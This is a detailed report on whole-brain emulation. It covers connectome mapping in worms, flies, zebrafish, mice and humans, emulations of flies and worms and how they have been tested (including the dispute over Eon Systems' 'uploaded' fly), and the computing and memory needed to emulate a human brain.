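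Tracing a neuron gives only its shape, but a modeller also needs to know at least whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. For the adult female fly brain, software assigned a main neurotransmitter to most neurons. A team at Harvard and Google used a more direct method on a seven-day-old zebrafish, bred so that its excitatory and inhibitory neurons carried different fluorescent labels. They photographed the labels with a light microscope and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Of 187,053 cell bodies, they report that 26,915 were labelled as excitatory and 14,510 as inhibitory, about 22% in total. The labels do not show which receptors these cells' partners have.

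### The connectomes that exist in late 2026

John White and colleagues published the first connectome, of the worm, in 1986 after about 15 years of work. Their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the task, so they traced the neurons on printed images with coloured pens. They also combined parts of five animals. Biologists have since mapped about ten individual worms and found that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A generic map therefore does not show the exact wiring of any individual, even in an animal known for its uniformity.

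| Animal | Part mapped | Size | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system | About 300 neurons | Complete |
| Fruit fly, female (FlyWire) | Brain | 139,255 neurons | Proofread, published in 2024 |
| Fruit fly, female (BANC) | Brain and nerve cord | About 10⁸ synapses | Published in June 2026 |
| Fruit fly, male | Brain and nerve cord | 166,700 neurons, 125 million synapses | Proofread, published in September 2026 |
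| Larval zebrafish (Fish1) | Brain and front of spinal cord | 187,053 cell bodies, 30 million synapses | Not fully proofread |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | Small fraction proofread |
| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 16,000 neurons | 104 neurons proofread |

Mapping has advanced furthest in the fly. FlyWire, a project in which scientists and trained volunteers corrected the software's tracing, finished mapping the brain of one adult female in 2024. That map stopped at the neck, so modellers could not follow a command from the brain to the legs. Two maps published in 2026 add the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) presents the female map, known as BANC. The male map appeared in the journal *Cell*.

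For BANC, the team also identified which muscles and organs the neurons connect to. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, most neurons that control a body part receive their strongest input from sensory neurons in that same part. The brain's links to these local loops are weaker. If the wiring is a good guide to what the loops do, an emulation of the fly's brain alone would lack much of the circuitry that controls its movements.

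The larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a finished whole-brain map. The table's synapse count comes from *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection of the larval zebrafish brain* (2025), which presents the Fish1 dataset. A second dataset is more useful to modellers because it combines wiring, activity and behaviour from a single fish. Researchers at Harvard, Google and Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, recorded a larva's brain during a series of visual tasks and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. They succeeded only after hundreds of attempts, and the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes the result as the first whole-brain connectome of a vertebrate. In September 2026, however, Januszewski and Jain called the released data preliminary and described a fully proofread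 zebrafish map as still "upcoming". Harvard University, Institut de la Vision and Konstanz University have released Fish1.5, which similarly pairs activity and wiring for part of another larva's brain.

Nobody has a whole-brain connectome of a mammal. The mouse sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, but the team recorded activity from the same tissue before mapping it. The human sample is about 0.00007% of a human brain. A programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for mapping a whole mouse brain by 2033.

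### From a mouse brain to a human brain

The imaging time for a whole mouse brain is fairly easy to estimate. Its volume is about 500 cubic millimetres. With voxels 10 nanometres on each side, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels and the whole brain 5 × 10¹⁷. The best multi-beam electron microscopes can sustain about 200 million voxels a second, so one microscope would need

5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years

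Twenty microscopes could finish in four years. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the same number would need about five years.

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, which is 2,400 times that of a mouse brain:

80 microscope-years × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years

A project would need about 38,000 electron microscopes to finish in five years. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, the microscopes alone would cost $19 billion to $380 billion.

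Expansion would take even longer with the microscopes laboratories use now. One recent expansion method imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, can collect voxels 56 times as fast, though not yet at a resolution high enough for tracing. If engineers could combine that speed with the resolution required for tracing, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. These microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so buying enough to finish in one year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion.

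This estimate, which makes a human scan look feasible, covers only one pass over the tissue. If modellers need more proteins than technicians can label at once, each further round of staining would require imaging the whole brain again. Four rounds would bring the total back up to 64,000 microscope-years.

Correcting the tracing is a larger problem than imaging. Experts who proofread neurons in the human cortex sample spent more than 3.5 hours on each one. For a whole brain that would come to

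3.5 hours × 86 billion neurons = 301 billion hours

At 3.5 hours per neuron, proofreading a human connectome would take about 150 million people working full-time for a year. PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving would cut this to 3.8 billion hours, or 1.9 million people for a year. At $20 an hour, the work would still cost about $75 billion, or 88 cents per neuron. Schons calculates that mapping a human connectome for $1 billion would require the whole process, including imaging, to cost about one cent per neuron. The estimate of 3.5 hours may be too low, since some mouse neurons take longer.

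The Wellcome Trust expected imaging a mouse brain to cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading to cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The same 80-fold saving could cut proofreading to roughly $90 million to $260 million, about as much as the imaging. Schons now thinks that a combination of expansion, barcodes and automated tracing could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That is plausible if all three work together on a whole brain, which nobody has tried. Estimates of today's costs vary widely. Schons puts proofreading at around $1,000 per rodent neuron, or $70 billion for a mouse brain, more than three times the Wellcome Trust's highest figure.

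The images also take up a lot of space. At two bytes per voxel, images of a mouse brain fill one exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain about 2,400 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite compression methods that shrink such data by up to 128 times, which would leave about 19 exabytes for a human brain. Storing that much at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $4.5 billion a year. The finished wiring diagram would need only a few thousand terabytes, so researchers would be tempted to delete the images after tracing the wiring, but they could then no longer check doubtful connections.

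### Why wiring will outrun activity in mammals

Most of the obstacles to mapping a mammal's brain are problems of scale, which more money for microscopes can help solve. Fixed tissue does not move or decay much, so a laboratory can cut it into blocks, divide them among thousands of microscopes and image them over several years.

None of this is possible in a living brain. Brain tissue scatters light, so two-photon microscopes can follow single neurons only to a depth of about a millimetre. Electrodes reach deeper, but each one damages tissue, and inserting enough to reach every neuron would destroy the brain. Magnetic resonance imaging can scan a whole brain harmlessly, but it averages over many thousands of neurons. To learn how all the neurons interact, experimenters also have to record them all at once, whereas a mapping team can image one block of tissue this year and the next block later.

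Recording brain activity in people is further limited because calcium and voltage imaging depend on genetically modified neurons. Single-cell recordings in humans cover tiny regions and come mostly from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that modellers of large brains will have to infer much of what neurons do from their structure and molecules. They propose learning the rules for this inference in small animals, where researchers can measure function as well as structure and molecules, and then applying them to mammals. Januszewski and Jain describe an early example, in which a team led by Columbia University combined a connectome of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to model how the circuit learns. Nobody knows how well such rules would carry over from a worm or a fish to a human cortex.

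The small fish *Danionella* may help narrow the gap. Unlike zebrafish, which develop a bony skull as they mature, *Danionella* never grows bone over its brain. Experimenters can therefore image single cells throughout the brain of a living adult (Bahramani, 2026, *A 2.5 µm adult Danionella cerebrum atlas joins BrainGlobe*). The project that Janelia announced in 2026, mentioned in The Transmitter's *Fashionable Danionella fish provide window into regeneration* (2026), uses this feature. It could give modellers recordings of activity from an adult vertebrate with mature behaviour, which larval zebrafish cannot provide.

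### When a scan fails

Some failures show up during tracing. If technicians lose a run of sections, many neurons will appear to end at the same depth. If the stain missed part of the brain, or the gel swelled unevenly there, splits and merges will cluster in that region. Proofreaders can repair some of the damage, and barcodes might help repair more.

If a scan looks perfect but misses some essential molecule, modellers will discover the gap only when the finished model's activity doesn't match recordings from the same animal. For a human brain, they would have almost no recordings to compare with, so the first sign of the gap might be an emulation that behaved strangely.

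How much a team could recover depends on the method. Some electron-microscopy laboratories keep their sections on tape and can image them again. Others shave away each layer with an ion beam as they go, so they cannot image it again. Researchers can apply another round of antibodies to expanded tissue if the target protein survived the chemical treatment. No method can recover a section that has disintegrated, or show how a neuron would have responded to a stimulus that nobody tried while the animal was alive.

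A team that has to replace a fly or a mouse can use another animal with somewhat different wiring, but a particular person has only one brain to scan. A careful project would therefore map several whole mouse brains and check that models built from them work before cutting into a human brain.

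## Building and testing emulations of worms and flies

To run a connectome as a program, modellers must decide whether each connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is, how each neuron responds to input, and how to link the network to senses and muscles. They have made the most progress with worms and flies.

### From a wiring diagram to a running model

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) published a method that several later fly models follow. They started from the FlyWire map and made each connection excitatory or inhibitory according to the neurotransmitter that software had assigned to the sending neuron. In the model, a neuron that releases acetylcholine excites all its partners, and one that releases GABA or glutamate inhibits them all. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number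 of synapses by a fixed voltage.

Every neuron in the model follows the same integrate-and-fire equation, with a second variable, g, for the input it receives from other neurons:

τ_m dv/dt = v₀ − v + g,  τ_s dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage and v₀ is its resting value, −52 millivolts. The time constants τ_m and τ_s are 20 and 5 milliseconds. The neuron fires when v passes −45 millivolts, and 1.8 milliseconds later the g of each partner changes by

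Δg = s × n × 0.275 millivolts

where n is the number of synapses in the connection and s is +1 if the sender is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory.

One spike through an excitatory connection with 20 synapses raises g by 5.5 millivolts, but g fades before v can rise as far. As a result, v rises by only about 0.9 millivolts, peaking about 9 milliseconds later. A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, which takes about 160 excitatory synapses acting at once.

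Shiu and colleagues took these numbers from earlier recordings and models, except for the 0.275 millivolts. They chose that value so that the taste of sugar would make a feeding motor neuron fire, so the basic sugar response can't count as a prediction. The model has no gap junctions, neuropeptides or plasticity, and its neurons don't fire without input.

### Predictions checked in living flies

This model has no body. Shiu and colleagues activated chosen simulated sensory neurons and recorded which others fired, especially MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in 1 of 100 simulations.

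They then tested the model against live flies in which a light could switch on one type of neuron. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but only 14 types caused extension, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of those 14.

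Across 164 predictions of various kinds, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% without this screen. One surprising prediction was that taste neurons called Ir94e suppress feeding, though too weakly to stop a fly that is tasting strong sugar. Biologists had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weak salt. Live flies behaved as the model predicted.

The team could also explain some of the model's failures. Activating Phantom, an inhibitory cell type, makes a live fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. In the model that neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in the animal but not in the model. When the team blocked a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells were silent.

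In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used training to find values that a connectome leaves out. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They fixed the wiring and left 734 unknown values, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strong one synapse is between each pair of types. An algorithm adjusted these values, without using any neural recordings, until the network could estimate motion in video clips.

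The team trained 50 such networks and compared their predictions with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Together, the networks correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and identified the neurons that detect the direction of motion. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknowns predicted responses to light and dark well but responses to direction poorly. Trained networks given only the wiring between cell types, without the detailed connections, predicted activity poorly. Accurate predictions therefore depended on both the connectome and the training.

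However, the 50 networks disagreed about some neurons, such as T4c, which responds to upward motion in a living fly. Some networks predicted a preference for upward motion, some for downward motion and some no preference, although their average errors on the video task were almost the same (5.297, 5.316 and 5.357). Networks with the same wiring and nearly the same skill can therefore work in opposite ways inside. The networks that were right about T4c had the lowest error, but by less than half a percent, so a recording from T4c would be a much safer way to choose between the networks. Choosing them this way would also correct the predictions for two of the neurons that feed into T4c.

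### Worms with simulated bodies

An animal's movements change what it senses, so modellers need a body to test most behaviour. Lei Ma and colleagues built one for the worm in 2024. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, their model, BAAIWorm, contains all 302 neurons, each divided into compartments, and includes gap junctions. The team adjusted connection strengths and delays until the simulated neurons matched electrical measurements from real worms.

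BAAIWorm's body is a mesh of 3,341 small tetrahedra with 96 muscles, moving through a simulated fluid. A food gradient drives the sensory neurons, the network contracts the muscles, and the movement changes how much food the worm senses. The model moves much as a worm does. Altering its synapses changes how it moves, but experimenters would have to make the same changes in live worms and compare the results to test whether the model is faithful to a real worm.

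A second model, modWorm, combines the connectome with seven modules for processes such as muscle movement and the sense of posture. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* reports that the model crawls forwards or backwards in response to suitable stimuli. It also describes removing neurons from the model to work out which circuits might control responses such as the reaction to touch.

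If two different models can both crawl convincingly, crawling isn't enough to show which one works like a worm. Randi and colleagues also gave reason to doubt what happens inside such models when they found that the worm's wiring predicted the spread of signals poorly, even after they refitted the strengths of its connections. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, note that modellers often leave muscle strength as a free parameter too, because it is hard to measure. A modeller who tunes the body until the simulated animal moves properly may be compensating for mistakes in the brain model.

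### An untuned fly with a brain, nerve cord and body

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues tested how much a fly's wiring can do when the model isn't tuned to perform. They built a network of 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses from the BANC map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, and kept every parameter value from the Shiu model.

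Before adding a body, the researchers tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know. They stimulated the neurons at one end, measured activity at the other, and wrote down in advance what would count as success. They also repeated each test on a rewired network, in which each neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but had random partners. A pathway passed if the signal got through in the real wiring but not in the rewired network, and the effect met a criterion based on the animal's behaviour.

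Seven of the 15 passed. For example, sugar activated MN9 and bitter tastes suppressed it. Neurons that detect an approaching object activated the giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers an escape jump. Signals generally reached their target when the pathway supplied at least 2% of the target's input.

Some of the failures had a clear cause. The giant fibre has only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neurons for the jump, too few to make those neurons fire in the model. In a real fly, gap junctions also connect these cells, but the map doesn't include gap junctions. When the team added a connection by hand, equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the signal got through.

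Two of the seven passes, both for steering neurons, are less convincing than they look. These neurons passed because they raised the activity of leg motor neurons on their own side. In the simulated body, that turns the fly away from that side, while a real fly turns towards it. In a real fly, the steering neuron DNa02 shortens the steps on its own side, but a silent network has no activity for it to reduce.

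Minnick and colleagues therefore gave every neuron random background input at 2 events a second. DNa02 now reduced activity on its own side, though by slightly less than the threshold they used. But the input also pushed the sugar response below its threshold, so the model didn't get both steering and feeding right either with or without background input.

### An odour code that was far too dense

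The model differed most from a real fly in how it handled smell. Flies learn about odours in a region called the mushroom body, which contains about 4,500 Kenyon cells in this map. In a living fly, 5 to 10% of these cells respond to an odour, so different odours activate different small groups. In the model, 68% responded to either of two test odours, and 90% of the most active cells were the same for both. Once activity had started, about two thirds of the cells kept firing without any odour.

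Most of the problem came from 105 excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe, where the fly first processes smells. These neurons and others excited each other, so the activity sustained itself. In a real fly, much of their influence passes through electrical synapses, and inhibition is stronger than excitation in this area. The model has no electrical synapses and treats every chemical synapse as full strength.

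Scaling the output of this one class of neurons to 0.15 of its original strength reduced the share of active Kenyon cells to 6%. This scaling factor is the model's only tuned number, and the team fixed the rule for choosing it before running the tests. The share had been too high partly because the software also mislabelled the APL neurons as excitatory, when in a real fly they dampen the Kenyon cells. Correcting that label alone lowered the share from 68% to 42%.

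### Finding and avoiding odours

For the navigation tests, Minnick and colleagues used the network without this scaling. They wrote fixed rules to connect it to NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body. Every 50 milliseconds, the smell on each side of the head and any approaching dark shapes set the firing rates of sensory neurons. The leg motor neurons then set how far each leg swings, while a controller in the body model coordinates the steps.

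The network does not work out which way to turn. A hand-written rule compares the smell on the two sides and shortens the steps on the stronger side, which turns the fly towards the odour. It multiplies those steps by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × v

where e measures the difference in smell, from −1 to 1, and v is the "valence", the only part of the odour rule that comes from the network. It is the activity of the mushroom body's output neurons that promote approach, minus the activity of those that promote avoidance, divided by a constant. If e is 0.5 and v is 1, the steps shorten by 40%. If v is zero, the fly ignores the smell, and if v is negative, the rule shortens the steps on the other side and the fly turns away.

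Twenty simulated flies, which differed in their random input and starting conditions, searched nine arenas for a total of 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls. They reached an average of 95% of the sources with the real wiring, 18% with rewired connections and 11% with the mushroom body disconnected. A random walk at the same speed reached 7%.

The team also recorded the leg commands from the real-wiring runs and replayed them to flies that started at a slightly different angle and could not use their senses. These flies reached 2% of the sources. Flies that started at the same angle with working senses reached 94%, so the successful flies were correcting their course as they went.

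The team then added an update rule. While a punishment signal is on, connections from Kenyon cells to certain output neurons weaken by

Δw = η × k × m

where k is the Kenyon cell's recent activity, m is the number of spikes in the output neuron and η is the learning rate. After six training sessions of up to six seconds each, the valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 flies had walked to the odour before training, and none reached it afterwards.

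Flies with the original network did not really learn about the odour, because punishment without any odour had the same effect. Their Kenyon cells fired constantly, so the cells' connections weakened even without the odour. In the version with scaled synapses, the flies avoided the odour only if it had come with the punishment. All 20 flies that received punishment alone still walked to it.

This result shows that a plausible learning rule can work inside a connectome model, but the researchers wrote the rule, chose which synapses it could change and switched on the punishment signal themselves. In a real fly, dopamine neurons would provide that signal. The result also depended on how the researchers calculated valence. When they used the total activity of all the output neurons instead, all 20 flies walked to the odour after the same training.

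### How much of the navigation came from the wiring

A month later, Muñoz Arias (2026, *The cyborg fly*) rebuilt the navigation experiment from its published description and fixed the valence at 1, so that the network could no longer influence it. The table shows the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

| Network | Minnick and colleagues | Rebuild | Rebuild with valence fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
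| Real wiring | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Rewired | 5.80 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disconnected | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| Random walk | 2.20 | 1.9 | Not applicable |

With a fixed valence, the damaged networks navigated about as well as the intact one. Even the real wiring did no better than a random walk when the turning rule was switched off. Rewiring had harmed navigation mainly by shrinking the valence, which the rule multiplies, from 1.50 to 0.15.

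The rebuild reached fewer sources than the original and missed Muñoz Arias's preset standard for a close match, partly because the published description left gaps. But the conclusion also follows from the formula for the steps, and it fits one of Minnick and colleagues' own results. In a smaller arena, their flies with a disconnected mushroom body reached every source once the team fixed the valence. They acknowledged that their experiment did not show that the connectome computes the turn. The gap between 95% and 18% is therefore evidence that the real wiring produces a strong tendency to approach odours, but not that it contains a working navigation circuit.

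Muñoz Arias also looked for behaviour that needed no added controller, using both the BANC map and the map of a male fly. Sugar made both flies extend the proboscis. When something pushed a leg joint, the leg resisted, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 set-ups with different artificial muscles and motors. Single legs could also produce a stepping rhythm, but only after a simpler equation for firing rates replaced the spiking neurons. Neither network could make the body hold itself up, walk on six legs or stay stable in flight.

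The study used more detailed controls than a single random rewiring. In one, neurons swapped partners only with others of the same cell type. Sugar still drove MN9, so this response depends on which types of neuron connect, not on the exact partners. A generic fly map could reproduce this response, so it is weak evidence that anyone has copied a particular fly. The same shuffle weakened the leg reflex in the male network, so that reflex is a better test of detailed wiring.

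The two maps sometimes gave different results. An approaching dark disc triggered a take-off signal in the male network but never in the female one. Because each map comes from a single animal, nobody can tell whether such a difference comes from sex, individual variation or gaps in the maps. The female map has known gaps in its visual system.

### Eon's fly

Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, had put the Shiu model into a body some months before these studies. Its video showed a fly walking, grooming and eating next to an animated brain. Its chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, March 2026). That figure appears to come from the 164 predictions in the Shiu study, which tested a brain model without a body, so it doesn't measure how accurately the fly in the video behaves.

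Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the demonstration works. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. One sets the walking speed, two control steering and others trigger grooming or feeding. Controllers in the body model, which developers had already trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements. The brain model therefore determines when the fly walks and which way it turns, but not how it moves its legs.

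Eon Systems listed many of the limitations itself. Its team chose the links between neurons and movements by hand and somewhat arbitrarily. Activity in the visual system was partly "decorative", with little influence on what the fly did. Learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing. The company also warned against treating the fly as proof that structure alone is enough to reproduce a fly's full behaviour. Andregg had already said in the announcement that the fly could not form long-term memories.

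Critics objected mostly to the word "uploaded". According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, head of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to the company, had advised against using it without very good evidence. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could have produced much the same video, with rules such as "if there is dust, groom". The Carboncopies Foundation adds that a body model with built-in balance and gait can turn even badly timed signals into normal-looking steps. Both criticisms are persuasive, because the video included no comparison with a script or a scrambled brain.

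Andregg replied to The Verge that uploading isn't binary and comes in "different levels". The essay argues that, by this standard, the Shiu model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as is any model that uses anatomical wiring. Andregg is right that emulation can come in degrees. On the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use, Eon's brain model would score well on the number of neurons and the detail of the wiring, and badly on plasticity and neuromodulation. But the public can't learn any of this from the word "uploaded". Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, has said that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

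### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another team released a deliberately absurd model to show how misleading realistic movement can be. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. They connected the fly's body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random and left the worm network unchanged. They then trained a decoder, a separate artificial neural network, to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements like those of real flies.

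The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs. Nearly all the useful learning had taken place in the decoder, so the walking is almost no evidence about how either animal's brain works. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga made a similar point about Eon's fly in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, suggesting that any random network attached to the body in the same way might produce walking.

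The sphinx doesn't directly test Eon's model. Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to reproduce that model, and its account describes ready-made walking controllers with hand-chosen links, not a decoder trained on the brain's activity. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* pointed out that Brunton's team hadn't replaced the worm's brain with a random or shuffled network, which would have tested their claim that almost any network would do. One reviewer suspected that rhythmic movements such as walking are unusually easy to produce this way, and that visual navigation would be harder. The same reviewer asked how the team could have detected that the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way.

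### A checklist for a claimed emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation. Its first shared benchmarks measure how well models predict future neural activity. Zanichelli's group also wants tests of behaviour and of responses to controlled interference. The worm and fly studies suggest six checks.

| Check | What testers should do | What it can reveal |
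|---|---|---|
| Held-out activity | Compare the model with recordings that nobody used to build or tune it | Normal behaviour with the wrong activity inside |
| Rewired controls | Repeat the test with shuffled wiring, a random network and a simple script | Behaviour that comes from the body or from added rules |
| Perturbation tests | Silence or stimulate the same neurons in the model and in live animals | A model that fits normal activity but not its causes |
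| Untrained interfaces | Fix the links to senses and muscles in advance, using anatomy where possible | A decoder that does the brain's work |
| New situations | Use surroundings and tasks that played no part in tuning | A demonstration with only one sensible action at each step |
| Learning over time | Train the model and live animals in the same way, then test both again later | A frozen model, or a lesson that the programmer wrote in |

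No worm or fly model has passed all six tests. The Shiu model has done best on perturbation tests and the Lappalainen model has done best on held-out activity, but neither can learn. Minnick's simulated flies learn, but over seconds, and nobody has compared their learning in detail with that of live flies.

Testers need enough shuffled networks as controls to distinguish an effect of the wiring from chance. With five, the real network has a one in three chance of scoring highest or lowest even if the wiring makes no difference, because it is one of six networks and could come first or last. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 39 shuffled networks. Testers should also record the same animal more than once, since a model can't reasonably be expected to match a recording more closely than a repeat recording does.

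The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking a model's internal activity for known patterns, such as the activity that works as a fly's internal compass, including when the fly isn't performing a task. To check for an individual's memories, researchers could train a fly to avoid an odour, map its brain and run a model built from the map without any further training. A faithful copy should avoid the odour, while a copy of an untrained fly should not. Psychologists could similarly test a copied person for memories that only the original had.

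## Computing power, cost and likely dates for a human brain

A model of a fly's brain runs on one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, so a human emulation would need a large data centre. Its size would depend mainly on the level of detail, the number of synapses and whether the emulation can learn.

### Counting the operations

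Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power needed at two levels of detail. The simpler model uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The other, which they call "moderately complex", gives each neuron five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley channels, and its synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. Both leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulation and glia, so both would be frozen emulations.

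The moderately complex model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps for each simulated second. Each step takes about 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse. For a brain with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, that gives:

Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Total: about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

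Synapses account for 98% of the total, so the result depends heavily on how many a human brain has. With 100 trillion, another common estimate, the total would fall to about 8 × 10¹⁸. Dividing each neuron into 500 compartments instead of five would only triple the original total.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do 67 trillion general-purpose operations a second:

1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (6.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 209,000 chips

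The same chip can do about 1,000 trillion low-precision operations a second when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, as AI models do. At that speed, 14,000 chips would be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues used the higher speed when they compared a human emulation with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI. The lower speed is more realistic, because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, in an irregular pattern that doesn't form dense blocks.

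### Why memory and communication run out first

Even 209,000 chips could not run this program in real time, because they could not read the data from memory fast enough. Each synapse needs three changing numbers and the address of its target neuron. At 4 bytes each, that is 16 bytes per synapse, or 2.7 petabytes for the whole brain (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Reading all of it 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so this would take about nine million chips.

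Most of that reading is unnecessary. A typical neuron fires only about one to five times a second, so at almost every step nothing happens at a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, using a single calculation to work out how the synapse's state has changed since the previous spike. If each update takes about 100 operations and each synapse receives one spike a second, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The neurons' own equations still have to run at every step, which brings the total to 3.2 × 10¹⁷, about 44 times lower than before. Fewer than 5,000 H100s could do that much arithmetic.

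Most GPU software for brain models does not yet work this way, but some specialised chips do, including those in Intel's Hala Point. That system has 1.15 billion simple artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the number of synapses in the human brain would take more than 1,300 such systems.

An event-driven program still has to keep every synapse in memory, including the inactive ones. Allowing 3 petabytes in total, and 80 gigabytes of fast memory on each H100:

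3 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 37,500 chips

Lower estimates, of 10,000 to 20,000 chips, depend on shrinking the data or using chips with more memory. Storing each changing number in 2 bytes instead of 4 would reduce the data for each synapse to 10 bytes and the total to about 21,000 chips. Schons estimates that a human brain built from the simplest model neurons would need 20,000 GPUs, and a mouse brain 20. That assumes the human brain takes up 1 to 3 petabytes, so at the upper end each GPU would need 150 gigabytes of memory.

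An emulation that can learn would need more memory, because update rules add variables to every synapse. If these variables doubled the data, the emulation would need about 3.5 petabytes, or 44,000 chips, even with shorter numbers. Modellers would have to delete more than half of the synapses to fit it on 20,000 chips, and more than three quarters to fit it on 10,000. The weakest synapses may be dispensable, but nobody has tested this in a detailed model of a whole brain.

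The chips also have to send each other spikes. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this traffic in a human-sized simulation on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The average message was 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Messages that small would use about 4% of a link's capacity, so the team bundled spikes heading the same way. Even so, the simulation ran at 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, roughly 1% of the hardware's theoretical peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸.

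Faster processors alone won't be enough to emulate a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has been tripling every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates would make computing about 240 times faster, memory 10 times and connections 5 times.

### Running faster than real time, and the cost of an hour

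To keep up with a living brain, the computer has to finish each 0.1-millisecond step within 100 microseconds, including the exchange of spikes. To run ten times faster, it has only 10 microseconds. With 20,000 H100s, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons, and their equations alone take

4.3 × 10⁶ × 345 ÷ (6.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 22 microseconds per step

This system could therefore run at most about 4.5 times faster than real time, even if communication took no time. More chips would shorten the arithmetic, but they would raise the cost and add more machines to keep synchronised. At 100 times real time, each step would last 1 microsecond, which is less than the 1.07 microseconds a message takes to make a single hop between nodes on LineShine.

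Spikes take time to travel along nerve fibres, which gives a simulation some time to deliver them. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the average spike was due to arrive after 76 steps, so the program could send it while other calculations continued. But some spikes had to arrive by the next step. An emulation on today's chips might therefore think a few times faster than a person, but not hundreds of times faster. Purpose-built hardware or a simpler model might raise that limit.

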